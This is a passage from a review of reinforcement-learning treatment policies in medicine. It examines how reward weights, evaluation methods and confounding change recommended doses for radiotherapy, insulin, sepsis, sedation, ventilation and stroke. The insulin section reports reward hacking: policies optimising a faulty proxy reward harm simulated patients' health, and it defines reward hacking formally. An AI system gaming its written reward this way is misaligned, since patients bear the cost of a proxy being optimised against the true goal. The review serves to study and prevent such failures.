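With the deep Q-network, the dose penalty lowered the total dose by about 10% and the number of fractions by 25%, so the dose per fraction rose by about a fifth. This could matter to patients because short-term side effects such as nausea and difficulty swallowing depend on the dose per fraction, and Moreau and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves these effects out.

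The DDPG policy trained with the penalty used a slightly higher total dose than the one trained without it. The change in reward can't explain this. Ignoring discounting, an optimal policy under the penalty could use more radiation only if it also did better on the original reward, and the policy trained without the penalty should already be the best on that reward. So either at least one of the two policies was not optimal, or the small difference arose by chance in testing. Both policies stayed close to the smallest dose and the shortest wait allowed, so the penalty could change little.

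The choice of algorithm also mattered far more than the choice of reward. Under the same "killed" reward, the deep Q-network used 11 fractions and DDPG used 35, partly because they had different actions to choose from.

Moreau and colleagues don't include healthy cell losses in their tables, so their results can't show whether the dose penalty spared tissue. In their images, healthy tissue has fully recovered by the end of treatment with the deep Q-network, but they say the model overestimates this recovery. They added the dose penalty to represent long-term harm that the simulator leaves out, so the simulator can show how the penalty changes the dose but not whether it benefits patients. The same is true of the drug penalty of Petersen and colleagues.

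### The same reward in three parts of the body

Ghislain, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning*, reused the "killed and dose" formula for simulated tumours of the rectum, head and neck, and lung. They credit the formula to Moreau and colleagues, but they divide the dose by 400 instead of 200, which halves the penalty for each gray. They don't explain the change.

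They report that treatment began with about 9,500 cancer cells and 4,200 healthy ones, and that the program always opened with 4 Gy, the largest dose allowed. On average this killed 82% of the cancer cells and 12% of the healthy cells. Measured in cancer cells, the reward is 7,790 for the cancer cells killed, minus 2,520 for the healthy cells killed and 1,000 for the dose, for a net gain of about 4,300. At the original weight on dose, the gain would still be about 3,300, so the unexplained change probably made little difference to the opening dose.

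The balance changes near the end of treatment, because killing the last 200 cancer cells adds only 200 to the reward, while even the smallest dose subtracts 250. The program had to give at least 1 Gy a day, so finishing quickly still limited the total penalty. If it could have given no dose, the printed formula might have favoured leaving the last cells to grow back. Moreau and colleagues guarded against this with their large rewards for success and failure, which don't appear in the later formula.

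| Tumour site | Conventional: dose, fractions | Learned: dose, fractions | Risk of complication, conventional and learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectum | 51.0 Gy, 28.3 | 25.6 Gy, 7.9 | 10.7% and 0.006% |
| Head and neck | 59.4 Gy, 29.7 | 34.0 Gy, 10.1 | 80.4% and 31.3% |
| Lung | 57.0 Gy, 28.5 | 35.0 Gy, 11.2 | 99.4% and 61.9% |

Ghislain and colleagues describe the drop in complications as a reduction in "healthy tissue damage" of 10.7%, 49.1% and 37.5%. These figures are percentage-point falls in the estimated risk of one complication at each site, not shares of healthy cells saved. A separate formula, applied after treatment, produced the estimates, so the program never received a direct penalty for complications. The researchers suggest adding one.

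That formula also uses the total dose without adjusting for fraction size. In the simulator's own equation for cell survival, a single 4 Gy dose kills about 32% of healthy rectal cells, while two doses of 2 Gy kill about 25% (before adjustments for oxygen and cell cycle). With fraction size included, the learned schedule for the rectum would do roughly 63% as much damage as the conventional one, rather than the 50% implied by the total doses.

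### Blood sugar risk against the cost of treatment

The insulin task of Pan and colleagues, described in the opening section, rewarded the program for lowering blood sugar risk, while the stated true objective was to lower the patient's expected bill. The program read a noisy glucose sensor every five minutes and chose each insulin dose based on the past four hours of readings and doses. As the neural networks got larger, treatment gradually became safer but more expensive, without the sudden changes in behaviour seen in some of the paper's traffic simulations.

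At the prices used, one emergency visit costs about as much as 4,200 units of insulin. A patient who cares only about the bill should accept extra insulin if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units. The larger networks used more than that for each visit they prevented.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator but made health the true objective, with a faulty reward that put too much emphasis on saving money on insulin. The harm was much larger. On the paper's health score, where values closer to zero are better, an ordinary starting policy scored −72.6, a program trained on the true objective scored −43.4, and one trained on the faulty reward scored −599.0.

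The faulty reward had looked reasonable because it rose and fell with the health score under the starting policy. This correlation broke down only once the program had optimised the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define reward hacking by two conditions: the written reward correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and optimising the written reward leads to a lower true reward than ordinary behaviour does.

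Their remedy is to penalise the program for moving away from the starting policy. Penalising changes in the choice of insulin dose didn't help (−73.4 at best), because slightly smaller doses, repeated every few minutes, add up to very different glucose levels. Penalising changes in the combinations of glucose levels and doses that patients experience worked much better, raising the score to −47.6. That recovers about 86% of the improvement available from training on the true objective.

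These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers chose using the true objective. A hospital that doesn't know the true objective couldn't tune the penalty this way. The method also relies on a decent starting policy, and it limits the damage from a wrong weighting of health against money but doesn't identify the right one.

### How far a simulated result carries over

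In a simulator, researchers can treat the same virtual patients twice, changing only one reward weight. If they repeat the training often enough to rule out chance, any remaining difference in treatment comes from that weight. Hospital records don't allow this, because each patient received only one course of treatment. A simulator also tracks outcomes that the reward leaves out, which is how researchers found the toxicity under the softened givinostat reward.

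But the *flip point*, the weight at which the preferred treatment changes, also depends on the simulated risks. Suppose a higher dose produces 12 extra responses and 6 extra severe toxicities per 100 simulated patients. It scores higher as long as one severe toxicity counts for less than two responses. If the real drug causes 12 extra toxicities instead of 6, the flip point is one response. At a weight of 1.5 responses, the program would choose the higher dose in the simulator, although the same weight would favour the lower dose in real patients.

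In the radiotherapy study, Ghislain and colleagues estimate that conventional treatment causes symptomatic lung inflammation in 99% of lung patients, which is implausibly high for a treatment in routine use. They had deliberately chosen a very strict setting for sensitivity to small areas of high dose. The learned schedule may still be gentler than the conventional one, but these percentages are not a sound basis for deciding how much tumour control is worth one case of lung inflammation.

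A tumour's biology can affect the outcome of treatment more than the reward does. Ghislain and colleagues tested their rectal cancer policy on tumours with different sensitivities to radiation, all within the range they had found in the literature. The policy eliminated every tumour at the middle and high values but none at the lowest, where cancer cells grew back faster than the permitted doses could kill them. Retraining the policy on the resistant tumour with the same reward didn't help.

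*Advances in polycythemia vera treatment with targeted therapies and clinical trials* reports that more than 70% of patients in a phase Ib/II trial of givinostat had an overall response, a category that normally includes partial responses. The simulated protocol produced *complete* responses in about 80%, a different measure, so the comparison neither confirms nor refutes the simulator. Even a matching rate of complete responses wouldn't confirm the flip point, which depends on how response and toxicity both change with the dose. Testing that would require a trial in which patients receive different doses, and De Carlo and colleagues know of only one dosing program of this kind, for the anaesthetic propofol, that anyone has tested outside a simulator.

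## Hospital records: the same patients under different rewards

Researchers use hospital records to test whether a different reward function leads to different advice. They train several policies on the same records, changing only the reward, and compare the doses the policies recommend for the same patients. The records can't show how a patient would have done on a different dose.

These studies usually compare the policies' estimated returns as well, but returns are harder to interpret because the reward function also sets their scale. *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023) estimated the return of doctors' actual treatment under two reward functions. The upper estimates were 56.40 and 54.55 points, although the patients and their doses were identical.

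### A penalty for low blood pressure

Drudi and colleagues used records of 20,496 intensive care stays with sepsis from the MIMIC-III database. They divided the records into four-hour steps, from a day before the estimated onset of sepsis to two days after. They sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups, and the program chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor for each group. The patients, groups, treatments and algorithm were the same for both policies.

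The first reward was +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not. The second added a penalty for low mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure in the arteries. It subtracted 1 point per four-hour step for each mmHg below the guideline target of 65 mmHg. Four hours at 55 mmHg therefore reduced the reward by 10 points, as much as a 5-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival (ignoring discounting).

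In patients with low blood pressure, the two policies recommended quite different treatment:

| Recommended treatment | Outcome only | Outcome and blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No intravenous fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor, 0.08 to 0.20 µg/kg/min | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor, 0.20 to 0.45 µg/kg/min | 12.6% | 23.0% |
| Vasopressor, above 0.45 µg/kg/min | 8.6% | 13.7% |

The outcome-only policy also recommended the maximum dose of fluid 48% of the time. With the penalty, the policy recommended less fluid and chose strong vasopressor doses more often. It recommended vasopressors less often overall, since the three dose ranges in the table add up to 50% of its recommendations with the penalty and 60% without it. Doctors gave these patients no vasopressor 67% of the time.

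The change is in the direction one would expect from Gottesman and colleagues' warning about rewarding blood pressure. This program still loses points for deaths, which limits the danger but doesn't remove it, because a drug's later harms are harder to detect in the records than its immediate effect on blood pressure.

Drudi and colleagues conclude that the blood pressure reward produced a better policy. Their lower estimate of its return was 88.64 points, compared with 86.01 for the outcome-only policy. They suggest that aggressive vasopressor doses may therefore be desirable.

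For any given policy, the blood pressure penalty can only lower the return. If the estimates are right, the policy trained with the penalty would score at least 88.64 with the penalty left out of the score, and so would beat the outcome-only policy on outcomes alone. A policy trained only on outcomes should do best on that measure, so something other than the reward must explain the result.

Drudi and colleagues attribute the 2.6-point gap to more frequent feedback, but noise seems more likely. More frequent feedback would be a good explanation if the program learned from one observation at a time, but they used policy iteration, which works out the best policy for a model of the patients and carries the final outcome back through all 750 groups, however late it arrives. The gap corresponds to about 1.3 percentage points of survival, and a lower bound also depends on how much an estimate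 varies.

Scoring both policies with the outcome-only reward would have been a fairer test. Xu and colleagues used the same reward to score three sepsis policies, which had been trained with rewards based on outcomes, physiology or both. The policies' estimated scores ranged from −45 to −13 points, even though all three matched doctors' choices for surviving patients at similar rates (25% to 28%).

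### Pain relief with and without a penalty for death

Intensive care patients often receive opioids for pain and sedatives such as propofol. Both can be dangerous, particularly in patients with several other illnesses. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths.

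They took 47,144 stays by 30,087 adults from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same hospital database. Every hour, the program sets the doses of four kinds of drug: opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines (another class of sedative) and dexmedetomidine (a sedative that also relieves pain). It sees vital signs, blood tests, pain reports and past doses, but no diagnoses. The reward for each hour is

reward = −w(pain) × (pain score / maximum score) / (hours in the stay)

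and the last hour subtracts a further w(death) if the patient died by 30 days after discharge. The first policy used a w(death) of zero. For the second, w(death) was ten times w(pain).

Dividing by the length of the stay means that a whole stay at maximum pain lowers the reward by 1 × w(pain), however long it lasts. A death lowers it by ten times as much. Drug doses change the risk of death but rarely make it certain. Under this reward, relieving a patient of maximum pain for the whole stay offsets a 10-percentage-point increase in the risk of dying, and lowering average pain by a fifth of the scale offsets a 2-percentage-point increase. Some patients might accept that exchange, but most people would not describe it as putting survival first. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe the second policy that way because no improvement in pain can make up for a certain death.

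Discounting at 0.99 per hour further weakens the penalty for death. At the start of a five-day stay, a death at the end counts for 30% of its full penalty, while the pain terms, spread over the stay, count for 58% of theirs on average. This reduces the ten-to-one ratio to about five to one, or to 2.4 to one for a ten-day stay.

The researchers chose the ratio of ten, and settings such as network size, by how well the networks fitted the validation data. This is a reasonable way to choose a network, but not a basis for deciding how to weigh pain relief against death.

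The two policies had the same design apart from the reward. Both had to stay close to doctors' doses, and training rescaled the estimated values so that the larger numbers in the second reward didn't weaken this constraint. On average, both policies recommended doses similar to the doctors'.

The policies diverged as patients' other illnesses grew in number and severity. The pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol than doctors gave, while the second policy cut opioids and relied on steadier propofol. In one very ill patient, the second policy tended to give less opioid than either the doctors or the pain-only policy, which is consistent with guidelines for fragile patients.

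This is good evidence that the penalty for death changed the advice, and the change makes clinical sense. It is less certain how much of the change would appear in another training run. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test patients, which doesn't capture differences between runs, and Romero-Hernández and Camara leave a full sensitivity analysis to future work.

They also measured how close each patient's actual doses were to each policy's recommendations and compared this with who died. Patients whose doses were closer to the pain-only policy died slightly more often (rank correlation 0.119, on a scale from −1 to 1), while those whose doses were closer to the second policy died less often (−0.316).

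The same pattern can appear when the drugs have no effect on survival, so it does not show that the second reward saved lives. Suppose 100 fairly healthy patients each have a 5% risk of death and 100 frail patients each have a 25% risk, whatever drugs they get. Doctors' doses happen to be close to the policy's in 80 of the healthy patients and 40 of the frail ones. Mortality is then 12% among the patients with close doses (14 of 120) and 20% among the rest (16 of 80).

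Something like this probably happened in the study. The more illnesses patients had, the further doctors' doses were from the second policy and the closer they were to the pain-only policy. Propofol was also a main contributor to the link between the second policy and lower mortality. Since propofol lowers blood pressure, doctors tend to avoid it in unstable patients, which could make the drug look protective.

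Another result also suggests that closeness to a policy doesn't measure the effect of following it. Lower pain was more strongly correlated with closeness to the second policy than with closeness to the pain-only policy. If closeness measured the effect, adding a second aim would have reduced pain more than aiming only to reduce pain. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the findings preliminary and say that the correlations don't show causation.

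### Six weights for the same ventilator reward

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, varied a weight more systematically. They used records of 1,118 admissions of patients with severe COVID-19 to Dutch intensive care units. The program chose the ventilator's oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths.

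Its intermediate reward depended on how well the lungs took up oxygen and removed carbon dioxide, and its terminal reward depended on survival, speed of discharge and whether the patient went home. The researchers multiplied the intermediate reward by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 and left the terminal reward unchanged.

In the study's supplement, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, a patient with good oxygen uptake earns 3 points per hourly step before weighting. Good uptake means a P/F ratio, which compares the oxygen in the blood with the oxygen in the air the patient breathes, above 300. The largest bonuses for a quick discharge home add up to 300 points. Without discounting, good oxygen uptake takes 400 hours, or about 17 days, to earn as much at a weight of 0.25, but only 12.5 hours at a weight of 8. At the higher weight, keeping a recovering patient in intensive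 care for another day could therefore raise the return more than a prompt discharge.

The experiment's weights left some choices in the terminal rewards unchanged. A death in the third or fourth week subtracts at least 100 points in intensive care but only 10 elsewhere in the hospital. As printed, the formula also subtracts a point when a low P/F ratio improves by more than 20% and adds one when it worsens by that much, and it has the same reversal for carbon dioxide removal. These are probably misprints, but anyone who copied the formula would reward a program when lung function worsened.

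Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models with different weights, network designs and training settings. Each model produced two policies, one with a limit on how far the treatment settings could move at once and one without, for a total of 138,240. Of these, 17,182 performed well in the first round of scoring. The team then used *cross off-policy evaluation*, which scores each policy under the five weights it wasn't trained on, and found that 44% of the 17,182 were suboptimal under those weights.

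Those policies recommended the same settings in both rounds, so the 44% reflects how much the estimated value depends on the weights, not how much the weights change ventilation. Measuring the effect on ventilation would require comparing the settings that policies trained at 0.25 and at 8 recommend for the same patient.

The method is useful to a hospital that doesn't know the right weight, since a policy that scores well at all six weights is safer than one that does so at only one. But if patients care far more about survival than about blood oxygen during treatment, a policy that scores badly at a weight of 8 may be what they want, and discarding it would be a mistake. Roggeveen and colleagues also note that each part of the reward has to reflect a desirable outcome by itself. If the signs were reversed in the program as well as in the supplement, the intermediate part would fail that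 condition.

With more than 120 candidate policies for every admission, some will look good by luck. Rescoring them on the same small pool of patients, with the same reward components weighted differently, may not reveal that luck.

### Seven ways to measure improvement in sepsis

In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) changed the outcomes in the reward instead of one weight. They used records of 14,012 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with hourly steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and built rewards from three pairs of measurements:

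- *Organ failure*: changes in SOFA and in a quick bedside version of it
- *Circulation*: changes in mean arterial pressure and lactate
- *Oxygen and clotting*: changes in blood oxygen and in the time blood takes to clot

A separate algorithm had picked the last pair as the measurements most closely tied to death. The weights within each reward came from a method that infers from the records what doctors seem to be aiming for. Yu and Huang trained a policy for each pair and for each combination of pairs.

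| Reward | Estimated value | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Circulation | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and clotting | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| Organ failure + circulation | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| Organ failure + oxygen and clotting | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Circulation + oxygen and clotting | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All three | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Doctors' treatment | −0.029 | 14.5% |

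In a group of this size, a fall in mortality from 14.5% to 11.3% would mean about 450 fewer deaths, and a rise to 17.2% would mean about 380 more. If the estimates were right, a poorly chosen reward could lead to worse treatment than doctors already give.

Oddly, circulation alone gives the worst policy, but adding it to oxygen and clotting gives the best one, and adding organ failure as well makes the result worse again. Measurements can work better together than apart, for instance if lactate matters mainly in patients who are short of oxygen. The pattern could also be chance, since the best of seven attempts will usually look better than it is. The printed formula may also matter, because it counts a rise in lactate in the same direction as a rise in blood pressure, although the first is a bad sign and the second is usually a good one. The reward therefore makes sense only if the inferred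 weight for lactate was negative.

The mortality column contains estimates rather than counted deaths, because nobody received these treatments. The estimates also follow the value column almost exactly, with mortality falling as value rises, so they offer little independent support. The next section discusses whether such estimates deserve any trust.

None of the seven rewards includes death, so all of them rely on proxies for it. Yu and Huang note that the standard sepsis indicators reflect short-term effects and don't necessarily track mortality.

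### Points for survival, for death or for both

Studies that reward only the final outcome differ in the values they assign to it. Nanayakkara notes that some use +1 for survival and −1 for death, while others use only a negative reward for death. A third group rewards only survival. For example, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses +100 for survival and 0 otherwise.

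The three forms can have different best policies only when future rewards are discounted. None of the studies in this section trains all three on the same patients, but the way researchers prepare hospital records suggests that the difference may often be smaller than the theory allows. Sepsis records usually cover a fixed window of about three days, and the terminal reward comes at the end of the record, even if the patient dies weeks later. If every record had the same length, discounting would shrink all terminal rewards equally and the three forms would have the same best policy. Their best policies can differ only because some patients die or leave before the window closes, which makes their records shorter.

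Sun and Tang compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same patients with the same reward, but they trained every policy with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so longer steps meant less discounting over the same period. In an 80-hour record, the 100 points for survival are worth about 45 at the start with 1-hour steps and about 90 with 8-hour steps. They removed the discount when they scored the finished policies.

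Treatments missing from the records may cause a larger difference between the three forms. If a program keeps its estimates in a table and starts every entry at zero, the entry for a dose that no doctor gave to patients in some state stays at zero. Under a death-only reward of −100, zero is the best possible value, so the untried dose looks perfectly safe. Under a survival-only reward of +100, zero is the worst possible value, so the program avoids the dose. Under ±100 without discounting, zero corresponds to a 50% chance of survival, so the program would choose the untried dose only for patients whose chance of survival it estimates at below 50% with every other option.

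Researchers can prevent this by ruling out rare treatments. Drudi and colleagues dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, and Sun and Tang barred treatments that doctors were unlikely to give. A neural network extrapolates the value of an untried dose from other patients, so the effect is harder to predict.

All three forms also treat all survivors alike. Nanayakkara points out that survivors face a high risk of returning to hospital and a shorter life expectancy, and suggests taking their health at discharge into account. The ventilator reward does this crudely with its bonus for going home.

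### Short-term and long-term rewards, and everything else that changes the dose

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, varied the reward and several other choices, so their study gives some idea of how large the reward's effect is compared with the others. They trained a deep Q-network on data from the first 72 hours of intensive care for 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as the possible actions.

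Their short-term baseline follows the reward of Peng and colleagues, which gives points for lowering the logarithm of the patient's predicted odds of death. A fall in risk from 20% to 10% earns 0.81 points, while a fall from 50% to 40% earns 0.41.

Because of the logarithm, this reward can favour a treatment that raises the average risk of death. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of death, and a treatment lowers it to 1% half the time and raises it to 50% otherwise. The reward is +2.4 when the risk falls and −2.2 when it rises, so the average reward is positive. But the average risk of death rises from 10% to about 25%.

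The long-term rewards combine how long the patient survives after admission with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, and a constant, C, sets the balance between them. Only survival time matters when C is large, but the final SOFA score matters a lot among patients who live for more than a year when C is small.

The long-term rewards led to more high doses of fluid than the short-term reward did at every value of C. With C at 100, the policy gave the maximum dose 40% of the time. The policies also differed considerably across values of C.

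Some of the extra fluid may come from changes in how Lu and colleagues trained and chose their networks, and not from the reward. In this experiment they stopped training after 15,000 steps instead of the usual 100,000, to prevent overfitting. They trained five networks for each setting and kept one, but they had to choose it differently for the long-term rewards because their usual estimator of policy value didn't work there.

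Choices that have nothing to do with the reward changed the treatment as well:

| Change from the baseline | Effect on recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Past treatment left out of the patient's state | Vasopressor up 1.6 to 1.8 times, fluid up 1.7 to 3.1 times |
| 4-hour steps instead of 1-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| 4-hour steps with a different type of network | Fluid 20% more often, maximum fluid dose more than twice as often |
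| Different random starting values | Little change in fluid, large changes in vasopressors |

The first row has a convincing explanation. Too much fluid or vasopressor does harm that builds up over time, and doctors hold back in patients who have already had a lot, who also tend to do badly. If a program has no data on earlier doses, these patients appear only to have received little treatment and done badly, so the program overestimates the benefit of treatment. Without this data, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every step.

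The next two rows are more worrying because the effect of longer steps depends on the type of network. Longer steps mainly raised the use of vasopressors with the first type and the use of fluid with the second. Both types are standard ways to summarise a patient's history, and Lu and colleagues found no clinical or statistical grounds for preferring one. Sun and Tang also found that the effect of step length depended on the version of the algorithm, although steps of one or two hours did best overall in one of the two versions.

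Ji and colleagues also warn that policies learned from records are sensitive to subtle choices in study design. A sepsis policy can therefore change a great deal even when the reward stays the same.

The random numbers a network starts training from matter most for judging a reward experiment. In the baseline setting, Lu and colleagues found that policies trained from different starting numbers had similar estimated values but used vasopressors quite differently. If training can't identify the best of these policies, a researcher who trains only once reports one of them at random.

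Under the long-term rewards, the recommended treatments varied much more between starts than under the short-term reward, even though the estimated values again stayed close together. Repeated training is therefore most needed in studies that reward the final outcome, which include most of the studies that set a number for death.

Comparing rewards after a single training run with each can mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that over ten training runs one reward leads to the maximum fluid dose in 20% to 45% of steps, and another in 30% to 50%. A researcher who trains once with each could find that the second reward leads to the maximum dose anywhere from 15 percentage points less often to 30 points more often. Repeated runs are needed to see that it tends to do so somewhat more often.

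The comparison by Drudi and colleagues depends less on this kind of luck than the others in this section, because policy iteration on a table has no network to initialise. But a clustering algorithm produced their 750 groups of patients, and a different grouping might have led to different doses.

Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same under many reasonable settings, even if they cover only some patients. Clinicians could judge whether these make sense, and epidemiologists could estimate their effects with more stable methods. The search could also vary the reward weights. If the recommended dose for a group of patients is the same at every plausible penalty for death, nobody has to choose a penalty before treating them. If the dose changes with the penalty but is stable between training runs, the choice depends on how much weight a patient gives to each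 outcome.

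## Whether records or trials can show which reward is right

When two reward functions lead to different treatment, researchers could choose between them by finding out which policy is better for patients. Their usual estimates of a policy's value can't show this, because they are calculated in points using the same reward function that produced the policy.

In the earlier cancer example, a program trained with death at −40 chooses the aggressive treatment, which has a return of 2.0 under that reward. A program trained with death at −60 chooses the mild treatment, which has a return of 0.6.

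A researcher who scores each policy with its own reward function will prefer the aggressive policy, which scores 2.0 against the mild policy's 0.6, partly because the aggressive policy's reward function subtracts less for each death. Scoring both policies with the same reward function is fairer, but the aggressive policy then wins if a death counts as −40, and the mild one wins if it counts as −60. If training works, no policy can score higher on a reward function than the policy trained on it, so the result depends on which reward function the researcher uses for the comparison. A third reward function, such as survival alone, is no more neutral, because it gives cures a weight of zero.

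Researchers can avoid this circularity by estimating each outcome separately, since a death rate of 10% means the same thing under any reward. They would still need off-policy evaluation to estimate that rate from records, and that method has its own problems.

### Reweighting the patients who match

*Importance sampling* is the method from the opening section that gives extra weight to patients whose treatment happens to match the new policy. It has three steps:

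1. For each treatment decision, divide the probability that the new policy would make that choice by the probability that doctors would.
2. Multiply these ratios over the patient's whole course to get the patient's weight, w.
3. Average the patients' returns, G, using these weights.

Komorowski and colleagues used a common variant, *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the total weight:

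estimated value = Σ(w × G) / Σw

Suppose 1,000 patients each had three treatment decisions, and at each one doctors had a one-in-five chance of choosing what the new policy always chooses. About 8 patients (0.2³ × 1,000) would have received the policy's choice all three times. Each gets a weight of 125, and the other 992 get zero. If 6 of the 8 survived, the estimated survival rate is 75%. With one more survivor it would be 87.5%, so a single patient's outcome can change the estimate by more than most of the differences between rewards in the previous section.

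Fewer patients' records match the learned policy throughout when the course of treatment is longer. If doctors have a 30% chance of agreeing with the policy at each of 18 steps in a sepsis record, about 4 in 10 billion patients will match at every step. Researchers can cap the largest weights to steady the estimate, but this generally pulls it towards the results of the treatment doctors already give.

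The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one of ten patients has a weight of 91 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 100² / (91² + 9), or about 1.2. The estimate is then about as reliable as one based on a single patient.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

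*Fitted Q-evaluation* doesn't need patients who match the policy throughout. It estimates a Q-function for one fixed policy:

1. Start with a guess for the value of each treatment in each state.
2. For every recorded step, add the reward to the discounted value of the next state, assuming that the new policy chooses the next treatment.
3. Fit a regression or neural network to these totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the improved estimates until they settle.
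5. Average the values of the policy's first treatments over the patients' starting states.

In the opening section's Q-learning example, the reward was 5, and the next state was worth 3 with a full dose and 7 with a low dose. Q-learning added the higher value, 7, for a total of 12. If the policy being evaluated would give a full dose next, fitted Q-evaluation adds 3 instead, for a total of 8.

The network's predictions for treatments that few patients received are still guesses. The network also learns any distortions in the records. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of one common distortion, caused by averaging irregular records into fixed blocks of time. They trained insulin dosing programs on simulated records of type 1 diabetes, then tested them on virtual patients to compare the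 predicted returns with the actual returns.

Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate for Q-learning programs trained on the original timings. For programs trained on 2-hour or 4-hour blocks, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. All the programs trained on 4-hour blocks, the standard length in sepsis research, did worse than the treatment in the data.

One reason may be that when a high glucose reading and the resulting increase in insulin fall in the same time block, the reading can appear to follow the insulin. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs in real intensive care records. An evaluation that uses the same blocks repeats the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their simple simulator may overstate the harm that would occur in a real hospital.

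Neither method can adjust for something that nobody recorded. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) gives the example of patients who move to comfort care. If the records omit this change, a program may learn to withdraw treatment from similar patients who still want it.

### Fourteen reward functions for stroke

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) examines how the reward affects an evaluation in a Korean stroke registry. The study covers 44,894 of the registry's 129,033 patients, all admitted to 20 large hospitals after guidelines changed in 2018. The program chooses from six combinations of clot-preventing drugs, with or without a statin, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

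The standard reward uses the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), three months after the stroke:

final reward = −(Rankin score / 6) − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if the score is 0 or 1

A full recovery earns 0.1, the most severe disability short of death earns −0.83, and death earns −1.3. Compared with full recovery, death lowers the reward 1.5 times as much as the most severe disability does. A smaller intermediate reward depends on how stroke severity changes in the first 24 hours, but about 80% of records lack that measurement and get zero for this reward.

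Rhee first compared five families of algorithms under a common reward: conservative, batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning, decision transformers, and behaviour cloning, which imitates doctors. None showed a gain over doctors' treatment. The main comparison of the 14 reward functions used only conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for treatments that are rare in the records.

Importance sampling was hopeless even with only two decisions. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Fitted Q-evaluation gave these estimates of the learned policy's gain over doctors:

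| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Prognosis removed from the final outcome | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
| Prognosis removed from the final outcome and the penalty | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 0.001 |
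| One-year outcome, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | 0.843 |

The deterioration penalty subtracts 0.2 if a patient's stroke severity score worsens by at least 4 points within 72 hours. With this penalty, the gain looks highly significant, and a researcher could easily have published it as an improvement on doctors' decisions. But the gain was only 0.0101, about 6% of the 0.167 that one point on the Rankin scale is worth. Rhee treats one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

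### How a patient's prognosis can look like a benefit

To remove the effect of prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 features available before treatment. The new final reward is (predicted score − actual score) / 6. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3 produces a reward of 0.167, while a patient with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 2 produces −0.167, even though the second patient is less disabled.

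Suppose, as an invented example, that drugs A and B work equally well, and that 100 patients with mild strokes will end with a score of 1 and 100 with severe strokes will end with a score of 4. Doctors give A to 80 of the mild patients and 20 of the severe ones, and B to everyone else. The average score is then 1.6 with A and 3.4 with B. An evaluation that separates mild from severe strokes perfectly will show no difference between the drugs. If it separates them only partly, some of the 1.8-point gap will look like a benefit of a policy that switches patients from B to A. Subtracting each patient's predicted score from the actual score leaves every patient at zero, which removes the false benefit.

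Rhee calls this problem *reward-embedded confounding*, because the outcome in the reward reflects how ill patients were before treatment as well as what the treatment did. A two-by-two experiment removed prognosis from the final outcome, from the deterioration penalty, from both or from neither:

| | Original penalty | Penalty with prognosis removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original final outcome | +0.0101 | About +0.006 |
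| Final outcome with prognosis removed | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

The average effects in the paper imply the +0.006. Removing prognosis from the final outcome alone lowers the estimate by 0.0167, while removing it from both parts of the reward lowers it by only 0.0076, which is why the paper attributes 218.6% of the change to the final outcome. With only the final outcome corrected, the estimate is −0.0065 and its 95% interval lies entirely below zero, so a half-corrected reward makes the learned policy look worse than doctors' treatment.

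The *E-value*, a common check for hidden bias, missed the problem because it estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away a result, and the severity of the stroke was in the records. It was a reassuring 18.37 for the reward with the deterioration penalty. The conversion to an E-value is also non-standard here, and the result ranges from 18 to 302 depending on how many of the repeated estimates count as independent.

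### Is the reward really at fault?

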